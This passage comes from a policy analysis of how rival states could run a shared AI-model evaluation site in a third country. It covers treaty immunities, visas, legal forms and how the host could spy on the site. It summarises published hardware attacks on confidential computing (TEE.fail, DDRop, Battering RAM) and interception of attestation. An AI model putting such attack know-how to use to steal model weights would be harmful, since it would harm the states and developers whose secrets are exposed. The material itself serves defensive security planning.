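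The CTBTO agreement closes this gap. If one side names its arbitrator and the other hasn't within six months, the court's president can appoint the second. The two arbitrators then have three months to agree on a chair, who can't be Austrian. A host could still stall the tribunal for about nine months. The site authority's regulations would stay in force during that time, but the agreement gives no comparable protection if H holds a shipment at the airport or keeps an inspector out. A and B should have the arbitrators appointed before the site opens, with the power to issue an order within, say, two days.

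A and B should also give themselves the right to bring a case. The parties to the Vienna agreements are Austria and the nuclear body. Under a similar treaty, if H copied A's weights, A would have to persuade the site authority to act, and B might prefer that the authority didn't.

The gap in the 1957 text is a practical concern. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law that prohibited offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States. The PLO had an observer mission at the United Nations in New York under the UN's headquarters agreement with the American government. The UN called for arbitration and named its arbitrator, but the United States declined to name one. In March 1988 the American government told the UN that US law required the mission to close, regardless of the headquarters agreement.

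The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. The court's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* recounts the American reply that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely". The judges answered 55 days after the request, which was fast for this court. In a unanimous opinion, summarised in the court's *UN Headquarters Agreement/ PLO office* (1988), they found that the United States did have to arbitrate, relying on the principle that international law prevails over domestic law. They didn't decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement, because the Assembly hadn't asked.

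The opinion was advisory, and the court had no way to enforce it. The mission survived because a federal judge in New York ruled in June that the new law didn't apply to it, and the government didn't appeal. A promise to arbitrate can fail at the first step, and a host's own courts can sometimes provide protection that an international court can't. The treaty should therefore let the site authority ask H's courts for an urgent order without waiving any of its immunities.

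### Keeping both teams in the room

The Vienna agreements protect representatives, staff and experts who need to work in Austria. Austria must help them enter the country and grant any visas free of charge and as promptly as possible. It may not exclude or expel them for their official work. These obligations apply even if Austria has no diplomatic relations with the person's state. The CTBTO agreement also provides identity cards that serve as multiple-entry visas.

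The UN's agreement with the United States contains similar promises, but the United States has repeatedly refused visas despite them. In 1988 it denied one to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him (Inter Press Service, *UN General Assembly Urged to Temporarily Move to Geneva*, 2025). It also refused visas to Iran's chosen ambassador to the UN in 2014 and to Iran's foreign minister in 2020. Iran complained that the headquarters agreement contains no grounds for such refusals, according to a 2020 UN committee report.

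In 2025 the United States denied or revoked visas for the Palestinian delegation. The UN General Assembly asked for an immediate reversal and voted 145 to 5 to let the Palestinians take part by video (United Nations, 2025). The United States denied the delegation visas again in 2026, and the State Department's reasons included Palestinian legal action against Israel in international courts (Associated Press, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation to attend the UN*, 2026). Diplomats already accredited to the UN could still attend. Days later, Iranian state media reported that the United States had also refused visas to members of the Iranian president's delegation (Jamaica Observer, *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members*, 2026).

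The UN has a committee for such disputes. In *Statement by the Chair of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, Michail (2025) listed visas and travel restrictions among the recurrent problems and repeated that a host's quarrels with a state must not limit that state's access. The committee has also repeatedly urged the Secretary-General to consider arbitration if problems persist, according to a statement published by the Permanent Mission of Cyprus to the UN (2026). American courts offer little help this time because they generally don't review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa, as Toda Peace Institute's *US bars Palestinian delegation* explains.

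The General Assembly could work around the visa refusals because speeches can be given by video. But during an evaluation, B's engineers have to check seals and watch the machines in person, and a video link good enough to replace them could also leak A's weights. If H refused visas to three of B's specialists, it could leave A's team almost alone with B's questions.

Expulsion could have the same effect. Austria may expel a protected person only for abusing the right of residence, and the foreign minister or another senior foreign ministry official has to approve the proceedings. Austria must first consult the state concerned if the person is a state's representative, or the head of the organisation if the person is a staff member or expert, but it doesn't need their agreement. Diplomats are protected by the customary procedure, under which a host can still send them home.

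A and B can't take away H's control of its borders, but they can remove the benefit of misusing it. Before the site opens, each could register a pool of perhaps thirty people, whose identity cards would serve as visas. The machines could require a person from each side to unlock them, and stop if either team fell below an agreed number. H could still delay a test by keeping B's people out, but it couldn't have the test run without them.

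A small host would probably find it harder than the United States does to defy the rest of the world, but it might also find it harder to resist pressure from the United States or China. The rivals' best protection may be the ability to leave. Moving the UN out of New York would be very difficult, but a site with a few dozen chips could move to another country within months if a second building were ready.

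### If the host ends the agreement

Austria can't lawfully end either agreement on its own. The IAEA agreement ends only if both sides consent or if the agency moves its headquarters out of Austria. The CTBTO agreement can end in the same two ways, and it also lapses after the first conference of the test-ban treaty's member states, when the permanent organisation would take over from the preparatory commission.

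A government asked to host rival AI models might insist on a right to leave. A and B could accept that if the notice period were long enough to empty the building, and if every immunity lasted until they had finished. The Vienna agreements keep the necessary clauses alive while a departing body winds up its work and disposes of its property, but they naturally contain no procedure for AI models. An orderly closure could go like this:

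1. H gives notice. The site accepts no new models or questions, and any test that is already running either finishes within a few days or stops.
2. The machines erase the keys to the weights and the questions, which takes seconds. What remains on the drives is unreadable.
3. Both teams watch as the site staff wipe the drives and then shred them, along with any other part that can store data.
4. A and B take the remaining equipment home under the export clause, or crush it if they can't agree that it is clean.
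5. H takes back an empty building.

The rivals would lose a test and some hardware, but not the originals of their models and questions. They could lose more under the more ambitious proposal, in which they also train models at the site, because the only copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might then be in H. A would need an encrypted backup at home, perhaps with the key divided between A and B so that A couldn't use the model outside the agreement.

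If H sent soldiers instead of a letter, the treaty would no longer stop them, and the secrecy of the weights would depend on the emergency wipe. A successful wipe would leave H with shredded or unreadable drives and a few dozen chips. A could check the alarm records if its team got them out, but it might never be certain that the wipe had finished in time, so it would have to plan as if H had the weights.

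## Who could own and run the site?

H has to grant immunity to someone, and in Vienna the holders are organisations with legal personality, meaning they can own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own names. Two rivals testing a few models a year may not want to found such an organisation, and they have at least four alternatives. Their choice affects how soon they could start, who gives the staff orders, and whether H's promises cover the servers.

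| Legal form | How it comes into being | Rough time | Who directs the staff | Does the immunity extend to the servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New international organisation | A founding treaty, then an agreement with H | One to several years | Its own head, under a board of member states | Yes, as its property and archives |
| Two-state commission | An agreement between A and B, then one with H | Six months to two years | A and B, through their own officials | Yes, if H grants it full immunities |
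| Embassy premises | H accepts the rooms as part of one rival's embassy | Weeks or months | That rival's ambassador | Yes, but one rival controls them |
| Data embassy | A treaty between H and the state that stores the data | About a year | The storing state, though H may run the building | Yes, if the treaty names them |
| Private operator | A contract under H's law | A few months | The company's managers | No |

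The times are estimates for the legal work alone, and building the machine hall could take longer.

A new organisation would have the most independent staff, because officials of such bodies normally promise to take no instructions from any government, including their own. But states would usually have to ratify its founding treaty, which in the United States normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The IAEA's statute took effect nine months after states approved it in October 1956, and A and B probably couldn't expect to move much faster.

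The states that signed the test-ban treaty worked around the delay by setting up the CTBTO's preparatory commission in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature. The commission signed its agreement with Austria four months later and has worked in Vienna for almost thirty years, though the treaty still isn't in force. A and B could also create a preparatory commission and start testing models before their legislatures vote.

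### What a host can grant without a new treaty

Some host countries have laws that let the government grant immunities without going back to parliament each time. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lists thirteen kinds of institution that can receive them, from intergovernmental organisations to arbitration tribunals. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decides case by case and can sign the agreements itself. If the immunities will last a year or more, it must first consult the canton where the institution will be. The full set of immunities makes premises, property and archives inviolable, so it would cover servers the institution owns.

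A two-state commission would fit the Act's category for bodies that a treaty creates to help carry it out. A and B would still need a treaty with each other but wouldn't have to found an organisation. The commission would also have to be non-profit, work in international relations and be of "special interest" to Switzerland. A company that sells evaluations would fail the non-profit condition, and the Act excludes non-governmental organisations from immunities.

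If the AI agencies of A and B set up a joint association, Switzerland might class it as a "quasi-governmental" organisation. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), such an organisation can have inviolable archives but not inviolable premises, so Swiss police could enter the machine hall even though they couldn't read the association's files.

The ordinance would also allow A and B to hold a trial run without creating an institution. Switzerland can give full immunities to special missions, which are temporary delegations, when two states meet on its soil or when it acts as a go-between. A and B could each send a delegation and a few chips for two weeks. They would have to agree which delegation owned the machine that ran the test. That might make the trial unworkable for a secret model, but they could rehearse with a published one.

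The main drawback of the Swiss Act is that the Federal Council can revoke immunities, or even rescind an agreement, if it finds the holder has abused its immunities. A and B should therefore insist on an agreement that requires arbitration of any accusation of abuse before H can act on it.

Austria's equivalent is the *Amtssitzgesetz*, or seat law, in force since May 2021. The government can grant immunities by ordinance or by a simple agreement once a parliamentary committee has consented. Institutions that several states have set up without legal personality under international law can receive the same immunities as a full international organisation. The government's explanatory notes on the law (*Erläuterungen*) give the example of the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. In 1997 that secretariat needed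 its own act of parliament to be able to sign contracts in Austria, whereas a minister's ordinance would now be enough.

An institution without international legal personality can't sign a treaty, so Austria would have to sign one with the states backing the institution. A would then be a party to the agreement and could itself bring a case against H.

Austria doesn't have to be a member of the institution either. The Austrian chancellery has relied on the seat law for the Vienna office of the International Vaccine Institute, which Austria doesn't belong to.

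But the quick Austrian procedure limits what A and B can ask for. Any grant of inviolable premises must allow the delivery of official papers and include special rules for emergencies such as fires. If A and B wanted to keep H's firefighters out of the machine hall in all circumstances, they would probably need a full treaty with a vote in parliament. The seat law also allows retroactive immunities when the paperwork is late. That may be fine for a tax exemption, but it can't undo the copying of a file before the immunity was granted.

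Singapore's law is narrower. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948* applies to organisations that Singapore belongs to together with at least one foreign government, and to any others that a minister adds to a list. The list has three entries, and the latest is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, added in January 2025. To qualify, a commission of A and B would have to admit Singapore as a member or have a minister add it to the list.

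The formal steps can be fast. On 16 January 2020, Singapore added the Bank for International Settlements to the list and published its immunities in the Singapore Government Gazette's *Bank for International Settlements Order 2020*. But negotiations come first, and the order may come well after them. Singapore signed an agreement for a World Meteorological Organization office in August 2017, and the *World Meteorological Organization Order 2018* took effect more than a year later.

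The Act protects archives and "premises occupied as offices", which may not cover a hall full of chips. Singapore's *ICPO-INTERPOL Order 2012* solved a similar problem for the police organisation Interpol by making a whole complex as inviolable as an embassy. A and B should ask for an order that names the machine hall. They should also ask Singapore to give up its power under the 1948 Act to withdraw immunities from the nationals of any state that doesn't treat Singaporeans equally well. Otherwise, B's engineers could lose their protection because of a quarrel about Singapore's diplomats in B's capital.

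### Embassies and companies

The rivals already have embassies in most plausible host states. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, H's officials may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, even in a fire, and may not search anything in it. This protection is stronger than what most headquarters agreements offer, and A could have it as soon as H accepted some extra rooms as part of A's embassy.

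H might object that an embassy is for diplomacy, not for running AI tests. It could also agree to modify the convention, as the Netherlands and United Kingdom have done between themselves for a British office inside the Dutch foreign ministry.

The bigger problem is that an embassy belongs to one state. If the machines were in A's embassy, A's ambassador would decide who could enter, and B's questions would be about as exposed as in A's capital. The convention allows two states to appoint the same person as their ambassador to a third, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China doing so. Embassies would be more useful for storage. A could keep its drive in its own embassy overnight between test sessions, and B could keep its questions in its own.

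A private data centre company would be the easiest to arrange. A and B would sign a contract with the company, and its managers would run the building under H's law. But the company would have no immunity, so a court order could reach its servers like any other firm's. A and B could sue for breach of contract if the company leaked a model, but no plausible damages would make up for the loss. A company is better suited to maintaining the cooling plant for a site authority that has immunities.

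### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia provides most of its public services online, and its government wanted a copy of the essential data kept safe abroad in case an attack destroyed its servers at home. It signed a memorandum with Luxembourg in November 2016 and a treaty in June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament approved the treaty in November 2017. The full text is in the bill, *Projet de loi 7185* (Chambre des Députés, 2017).

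Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg protects a room in Luxembourg, the equipment in it and the data stored there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, although they may assume they have it in a fire or another dangerous emergency. The servers and software licences are immune from "every form of legal process". All data that Estonia stores in the room count as Estonian archives, which are inviolable.

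That last clause would be valuable for an AI site because it would settle whether a file of weights counts as an archive. It would also protect a private company's model, as long as A's government stored it. But the equipment clause covers only what Estonia owns, so it would not cover chips that A rented from a cloud company.

The arrangement is widely known as a "data embassy", but Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the room is not legally an embassy and that the 1961 convention doesn't apply to it. Luxembourg's own law applies where international and European law leave a gap. An Estonian official told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction", but the treaty doesn't support that claim. The treaty also gives people no immunity, so an Estonian engineer who visits the servers has no special protection under it.

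Estonia can accept these limits because Luxembourg is an ally in the European Union and NATO. Luxembourg's government owns the data centre that houses the room, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. A rival could hardly accept H's civil servants running the building. Testing a model also requires decrypting it, whereas a backup can stay encrypted until somebody needs it.

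A and B could each have a data embassy in H, with A's weights in one room and B's questions in the next. But the test needs a machine that can read both, and if that machine were in either state's room, that state would control it. A and B would need a third room owned by a joint body, so data embassies could supplement a commission but not replace it.

Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their treaty with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg may then hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. An evaluation site would need much less notice, but its rules for returning data and equipment would have to specify which rival gets each drive.

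### A Scottish court in the Netherlands

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans. Libya refused to surrender them, and the two governments refused to give Libya the evidence it needed to try them itself (*Trial of Lockerbie Suspects Before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands*, 1998). After years of stalemate, Britain and the United States offered a compromise in which a Scottish court would try the men under Scottish law at Camp Zeist, a former air base in the Netherlands.

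The legal work was quick once the politics were settled. Britain and the United States wrote to the UN on 24 August 1998, the Security Council backed the plan three days later, and Britain signed a treaty with the Netherlands on 18 September. The treaty initially ran for one year, so it didn't need the Dutch parliament's approval. It took effect in January 1999, according to Overheid.nl's *Agreement concerning a Scottish Trial in the Netherlands* (1998), and the two governments later extended it.

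The Netherlands and United Kingdom's *Agreement concerning a Scottish trial in the Netherlands* (1998) put the premises under the "control and authority" of the Scottish court. Dutch law applied inside unless it conflicted with the court's regulations. During any dispute, the regulations prevailed, as in Vienna. The Dutch guarded the outside. The court's property was immune from search and seizure "wherever located and by whomsoever held". At an AI site, this wording would protect a server even while a contractor was repairing it. Britain paid for everything, including Dutch expenses, and made a deposit before each quarter.

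Two clauses in the agreement between Britain and the Netherlands would be dangerous at an evaluation site. One let the Netherlands take any measures it considered necessary for its national security, so it could have overridden the rest of the agreement on its own judgement. The other allowed the two governments to settle disputes only by negotiation, with no arbitrator. Britain could accept these terms because the Netherlands was a friendly neighbour with little to gain from breaking its word. But a host that wanted a copy of A's model would have a very strong motive to claim that its security was threatened.

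The court also differed from a shared site in who ran it. Libya didn't sign the treaty and had no part in managing the building. Libya did get a neutral location, observers chosen by the UN's Secretary-General, and a promise that Britain wouldn't take the men to its own territory unless the court convicted them or they agreed to a jury trial in Scotland. The United States also stayed out of the treaty, so the outcome would not bind it, as Klip (1999) pointed out in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands*.

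This was enough for Libya because it was handing over two defendants for a public trial. In the same arrangement for AI, B would run a building in H under B's law, and A would bring its weights there. That would hardly be better for A than sending the weights to B. Both rivals would therefore need to sign the agreement with H and have people inside the building.

The treaty's automatic expiry is worth copying. The treaty was to end the day after the trial was over, and it did so in March 2002, when the only man the court had convicted lost his appeal. A and B could likewise sign an agreement for one test of one model. H might accept that more readily than a permanent institution, and the rivals would learn how H behaved before trusting it with anything more valuable.

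### A US-Soviet commission in Geneva

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a joint commission to deal with questions about their new arms control agreements, including the treaty that limited missile defences. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many staff as it liked. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

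The two commissioners approved the regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission in May 1973, a year after the missile treaty. The regulations fill barely a page. The commissioners took turns in the chair, each side paid its own costs, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The commission had no neutral chair, joint staff or voting procedure.

Switzerland didn't sign the memorandum, which names Geneva as the meeting place but has no provisions on premises or immunities. The commission could do without such provisions because it held talks and had no equipment to protect. Delegates could take their papers back to their diplomatic missions at night, but racks of chips have to stay in the building.

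Still, a commission like this could become the site authority if A and B gave it the legal capacity to own the machines, full immunities and a permanent staff. This is probably the best legal form for a small site. Both Switzerland and Austria could give it the same protection as a large organisation, and the rivals would keep control. But it could act only while both sides took part. If B recalled its commissioner during a test, nobody would have the authority to run a building that contained A's weights. The agreement should provide for this, for example by having the machines erase their keys if either side stays away for more than a few days.

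### Who gives the orders

Someone still has to make routine decisions, such as whether to let a plumber in. A neutral director, from a country with no stake in the result, could make these decisions immediately and would have no reason to delay an unwelcome test. But A and B might argue for months over the appointment, and anyone who wanted access to the model weights would know whom to bribe or threaten.

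If the site had two directors, one from each rival state, neither could open the machine hall without the other's agreement. This would protect the secrets well but slow everything else. State A could hold up a pump repair until state B dropped a test that A disliked, and no one could prove that A's objection to the repair was a pretext.

H should act only as the landlord, providing land, electricity and guards outside the fence. Austria charges a token rent for the Vienna International Centre, where both nuclear bodies have their offices. A and B would do better to pay H a real rent and do their own repairs.

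A sensible division would give the joint directors authority over the weights, the test questions and access to the machine hall. A neutral manager, perhaps with a private contractor, could handle the cooling, payroll and canteen without needing to enter the hall. If the directors disagreed, the hall would stay locked and the test would be delayed. In an emergency, the manager should be able to switch off the power without asking anyone, but only the two directors together should be able to switch it back on.

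## Could the host state spy on the site?

A host state that acts only as a landlord still supplies the electricity, controls the roads and knows who works at the site. It would also have strong reasons to learn more. For now, we assume that the host favours neither rival and would spy only for itself.

A copy of A's model would give H abilities that it probably couldn't build or buy. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but two ordinary servers with eight H100 chips each could run a stolen model with a trillion weights. H might not be able to buy access either, because the American order that reserved Mythos 5 for approved American users made no exception for friendly governments. H's intelligence service could quietly use a copy to look for flaws in other countries' software. B's questions would be worth stealing too, since some would point to weaknesses that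 H could exploit abroad or repair at home.

But a small state that gains money and influence from hosting diplomacy has a reputation to lose. It is likely to be a covert adversary, an attacker who cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Suppose the model is worth G to H, exposure would cost H L, and the chance of exposure is p. H keeps its copy even if the theft is exposed, so it gains from spying whenever G is greater than p × L. If the model were worth $1 billion and exposure would cost $10 billion, the chance of exposure would have to be above 10 per cent to deter H. Nobody knows the real figures, but A and B can lower G by bringing less valuable models and raise p by making theft easier to notice.

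### From the foundations to the staff

H's best opportunity to spy comes before the site opens. In the 1970s the United States agreed to let Soviet workers build its new embassy in Moscow, and the workers cast the concrete parts where Americans couldn't watch. In 1985 the Americans stopped the work after finding listening devices throughout the structure. They eventually rebuilt the top floors with their own workers and materials, and the building opened in 2000.

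The host state could tamper with equipment on its way to the site. In 1984 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, found Soviet devices inside sixteen typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow and consulate in Leningrad. The devices recorded what the typists wrote and sent it out by radio. Soviet agents had probably installed them while the typewriters passed through customs. An AI server has far more places to hide such a device than a typewriter does.

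H's utility can measure how much power the machines draw. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Those classifiers used network traffic and readings from inside the machines as well as power use, so H would be less accurate with only a meter at the fence. The meter would still show when a test starts and how long it lasts.

A data line is more dangerous if A sends its decryption key over it, because A can't use attestation to check where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that silently divert a connection to another machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. H controls the cables outside the fence,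 so it would be well placed to try this.

H can also eavesdrop from a rented house next door, because electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals. In open air, the power of these signals falls with the square of the distance, so a listener 200 metres away receives one four-hundredth of the power that reaches a listener at 10 metres. A and B should therefore prefer a site in an open field to one on a city block.

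H can recruit a spy without having any access to the building. Keeping H's nationals out of the machine hall removes the people H can pressure most easily, but a foreign engineer may live in H for two years, with a landlord, a bank account and perhaps a local partner. H's intelligence officers would have plenty of time to get to know her. The site authority should assume that they will eventually recruit someone, and should never leave anyone alone with a machine. That rule should also cover maintenance visits, whoever employs the technician.

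### Cheap devices that defeat protected chips

In 2025 researchers showed that an intruder needs little equipment once inside the site. Their attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, each use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. By monitoring or interfering with the encrypted traffic, the researchers gained access to data that a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX and TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, should have protected.

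| Attack | Published | Cost of the device | Products affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Secrets, including signing keys for attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory; also Nvidia's attestation | Secret keys and forged attestations |
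| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Interference with protected machines; on TDX, their contents and forged attestations |

TEE.fail matters most for an AI site because it affects recent servers and extends to Nvidia's chips. An attacker doesn't have to open the Nvidia chip, because its protected mode relies on a protected environment on the main processor. The researchers told SecurityWeek that breaking that environment "breaks GPU attestation". They informed Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

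The chip makers didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel doesn't promise its products will stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. For the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended an optional integrity mode, which helps against Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected. That advice is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud provider, but for A it means relying on whoever guards the site to prevent these attacks.

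The main follow-up so far, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), makes matters worse. It describes a board that makes a processor read old data as if it were current. The board runs at the memory's full speed, and an intruder can install it in minutes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that no earlier active attack of this kind had worked on DDR5. In one test on Intel's TDX, the researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then put the original data back, so its attestation still looked normal. Intel's stronger integrity mode blocks that method, but an attacker can still use DDRop to make a rogue machine pass as a trusted one.

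The $159 price excludes the researchers' labor, which was the larger expense. But they have published the designs, and a state could hire people with the same skills. Three of the nine authors work at ETH Zurich, so Switzerland, a plausible host, already has such people at one of its universities.

The weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory, so a software update can't remove it, and a chip without it probably won't arrive soon. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Intel once sold a consumer version of SGX that resisted this type of attack, but discontinued it partly because it was slow.

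### The host at the machine and the host at the fence

If H's people can reach the machines, A should treat the chips' protection as a delay of minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop the Battering RAM attack, warns that an attacker can use it without leaving a trace. It names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery and access that a government compels by law. H could try any of these. A low chance of exposure also makes spying more attractive to a covert adversary, and attestation doesn't raise that chance if the machine still reports that nothing is wrong.

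A host that never touches the machines is much less able to spy, because all four attacks require an interposer in the server. DDRop also requires control of the server's software, so if A and B jointly install and lock that software, an intruder using DDRop would have to get past those controls too.

But some attacks work through software alone. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets whoever administers an AMD server read protected memory or forge attestations, and *SKYFALL* demonstrates another way to reach protected data on AMD processors. AMD can at least try to fix such flaws with updates. H's contractors therefore shouldn't administer the site's servers, even remotely, because a locked door gives limited protection if a technician can log in through a maintenance port.

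H could also attack a machine that has never been at the site. It could buy a server of the same type, extract the signing key in a government laboratory, and divert A's connection to that server. If H then used the signing key to forge an attestation, it would receive the key that decrypts A's weights. H would still need the encrypted weights, but it might have copied those at the border.

Sakurai's paper describes a defence against this trick. Each processor has a unique identity number, and the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each number. Before sending a secret, the customer compares the number in the attestation with the certificate. A key stolen from another server fails the check because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different number. The check adds only a few milliseconds.

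Sakurai assumes that the organisation is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. Neither rival could rely on H to vouch for that. A and B should each sign the list of chips after their own people have watched every server from unpacking to installation.

### What the United States did at the United Nations

The law would forbid H from doing most of this, but the United States accepted similar limits as host of the United Nations. The 1947 headquarters agreement makes the UN's district in New York inviolable. A separate convention, which the United States joined in 1970, protects the organisation's property from search and any other interference.

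In March 2003 the British newspaper the Observer published a memo leaked by Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In it, an official at the US National Security Agency asked GCHQ for help with a "surge" of surveillance against members of the UN Security Council. The United States, which hosts the UN headquarters, wanted to know how undecided members, including Chile, Pakistan and Angola, would vote on a resolution about war with Iraq. The targets included the delegates' emails and their home and office telephones. The delegations' offices are outside the UN building, but diplomatic law protects them too.

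In August 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in the summer of 2012. Within about three weeks, the number of UN communications the agency had decrypted rose from 12 to 458. In October 2013 a UN spokesman said that the United States had given assurances that it was not monitoring the organisation's communications and would not do so, but he didn't say whether it had done so in the past.

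In both cases the public learned of the spying from someone inside an intelligence service. The UN's security staff don't appear to have exposed either operation. A and B should expect the same difficulty detecting spying in H, and might never learn of a theft of weights unless one of H's officials disclosed it.

The penalty was also small, since the United States had little reason to fear that the UN would leave. A host whose site could easily move would have more to lose. The UN is also easier to spy on than an evaluation site, because thousands of people work there and have to talk to their capitals every day, while an evaluation site can run for a week without a connection. New York is therefore strong evidence that a treaty alone won't stop a host from listening, but weaker evidence about whether a host could get a terabyte of weights out of a sealed room.

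### The host as guard

A and B would also need H to keep other spies away. Hotels in Switzerland and Austria hosted much of the negotiation over Iran's nuclear programme, which ended in an agreement in July 2015. That spring the Russian security company Kaspersky found advanced spyware, Duqu 2.0, in its own network. It searched for other victims and found the spyware at three hotels that had hosted the talks. Duqu 2.0 was hard to find because it stayed almost entirely in the computers' working memory.

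Swiss prosecutors had searched premises in Geneva and seized computer equipment in May 2015, a month before Kaspersky announced its discovery. They later confirmed that spying software had infected a considerable number of computers at a Geneva hotel. The hosts had put police at the doors, but the hotels still ran their own computers. The Swiss prosecutors suspended the case in 2016 without identifying anyone. Austria also investigated. Press reports pointed to Israel, which denied involvement. Nobody has publicly established what the spies learned.

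A host state can also protect a site from foreign spies, as the Netherlands did in 2018 for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. On 10 April, four Russian military intelligence officers landed in Amsterdam with diplomatic passports. They hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped them on 13 April. The Netherlands expelled them the same day and said the officers had not got into the network.

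The officers had train tickets to Switzerland for the following week. According to Dutch and American officials, they planned to go on to the Spiez laboratory, a Swiss government institute that analyses chemical weapons samples for the OPCW. Swiss intelligence said it had worked with the Dutch and the British to prevent the operation. Hackers also tried to break into the laboratory that year, and it reported losing no data.

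Two of the same men had been more successful in Lausanne in September 2016. An American indictment accuses them of breaking into a hotel's wireless network during an anti-doping conference, reaching a Canadian official's laptop, and using the official's login to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada. Switzerland didn't stop that operation in time. Visiting engineers from A and B would need protection in their hotels too, and they should leave anything secret at the site.

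These cases make it hard to argue for a host with a weak intelligence service. The Dutch could recognise what was in the boot of the car because they had specialists in such operations, and those specialists would also know how to attack an evaluation site. A and B are still better off with a capable host service protecting the site from outside, provided that nothing inside depends on that service's honesty.

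Russia was a member of the OPCW when its officers parked outside. B could likewise station spies outside the site while its official team worked inside, and H would have to decide whether to expel them. The agreement should allow H to expel them without stopping the test, and require it to show both rivals its evidence.

### Recording now and decrypting later

H could also copy A's encrypted drive and store the copy until someone found a way to break the encryption. If its officials had the drive for 17 minutes, they could copy a terabyte at 1 gigabyte per second.

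Official warnings about this became more urgent in early December 2026. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA and two other US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should resist future quantum computers.

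Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a day later that one discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the algorithms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" and that criminals were unlikely to exploit it. But the concern at the site is H's intelligence service, which works in that domain. The NCSC still wants the highest-priority systems to complete the move by the end of 2030.

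None of this means that H could open A's drive today. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. How long a recorded copy stays safe also depends on how A sends the key. Most systems encrypt a large file with a secret key, then use public-key encryption to send that key over a line. A large quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key methods, but known quantum attacks would only weaken a good file cipher. If A's courier carries the key by hand, H has to break the file cipher. Because the agencies haven't named the affected algorithms, A can't rule out a problem with that cipher.

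A can avoid the uncertainty with a one-time pad. It fills one drive with a terabyte of truly random numbers, combines each with the matching piece of the weights, and writes the results to a second drive. Either drive alone contains no information about the weights, so H would have to copy both, and no later discovery in mathematics could help it if it had only one. A could send the drives weeks apart by different routes, use each set of random numbers only once, and destroy both drives after the test. One-time pads are impractical for most communication because the key must be as long as the message, but for one model this requires only an extra drive.

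Recorded questions may stay valuable longer than recorded weights. A model that leads the field today will probably be ordinary in a few years, so H would gain little from reading it in 2035. An industrial controller can stay in service for decades, so a question describing its flaw might still be dangerous in 2035. B has at least as much reason as A to use the pad, and its ten megabytes of questions would need only ten megabytes of random numbers.

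The treaty also shouldn't fix one encryption method permanently. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to. A and B should be able to replace a method within days, without asking H.

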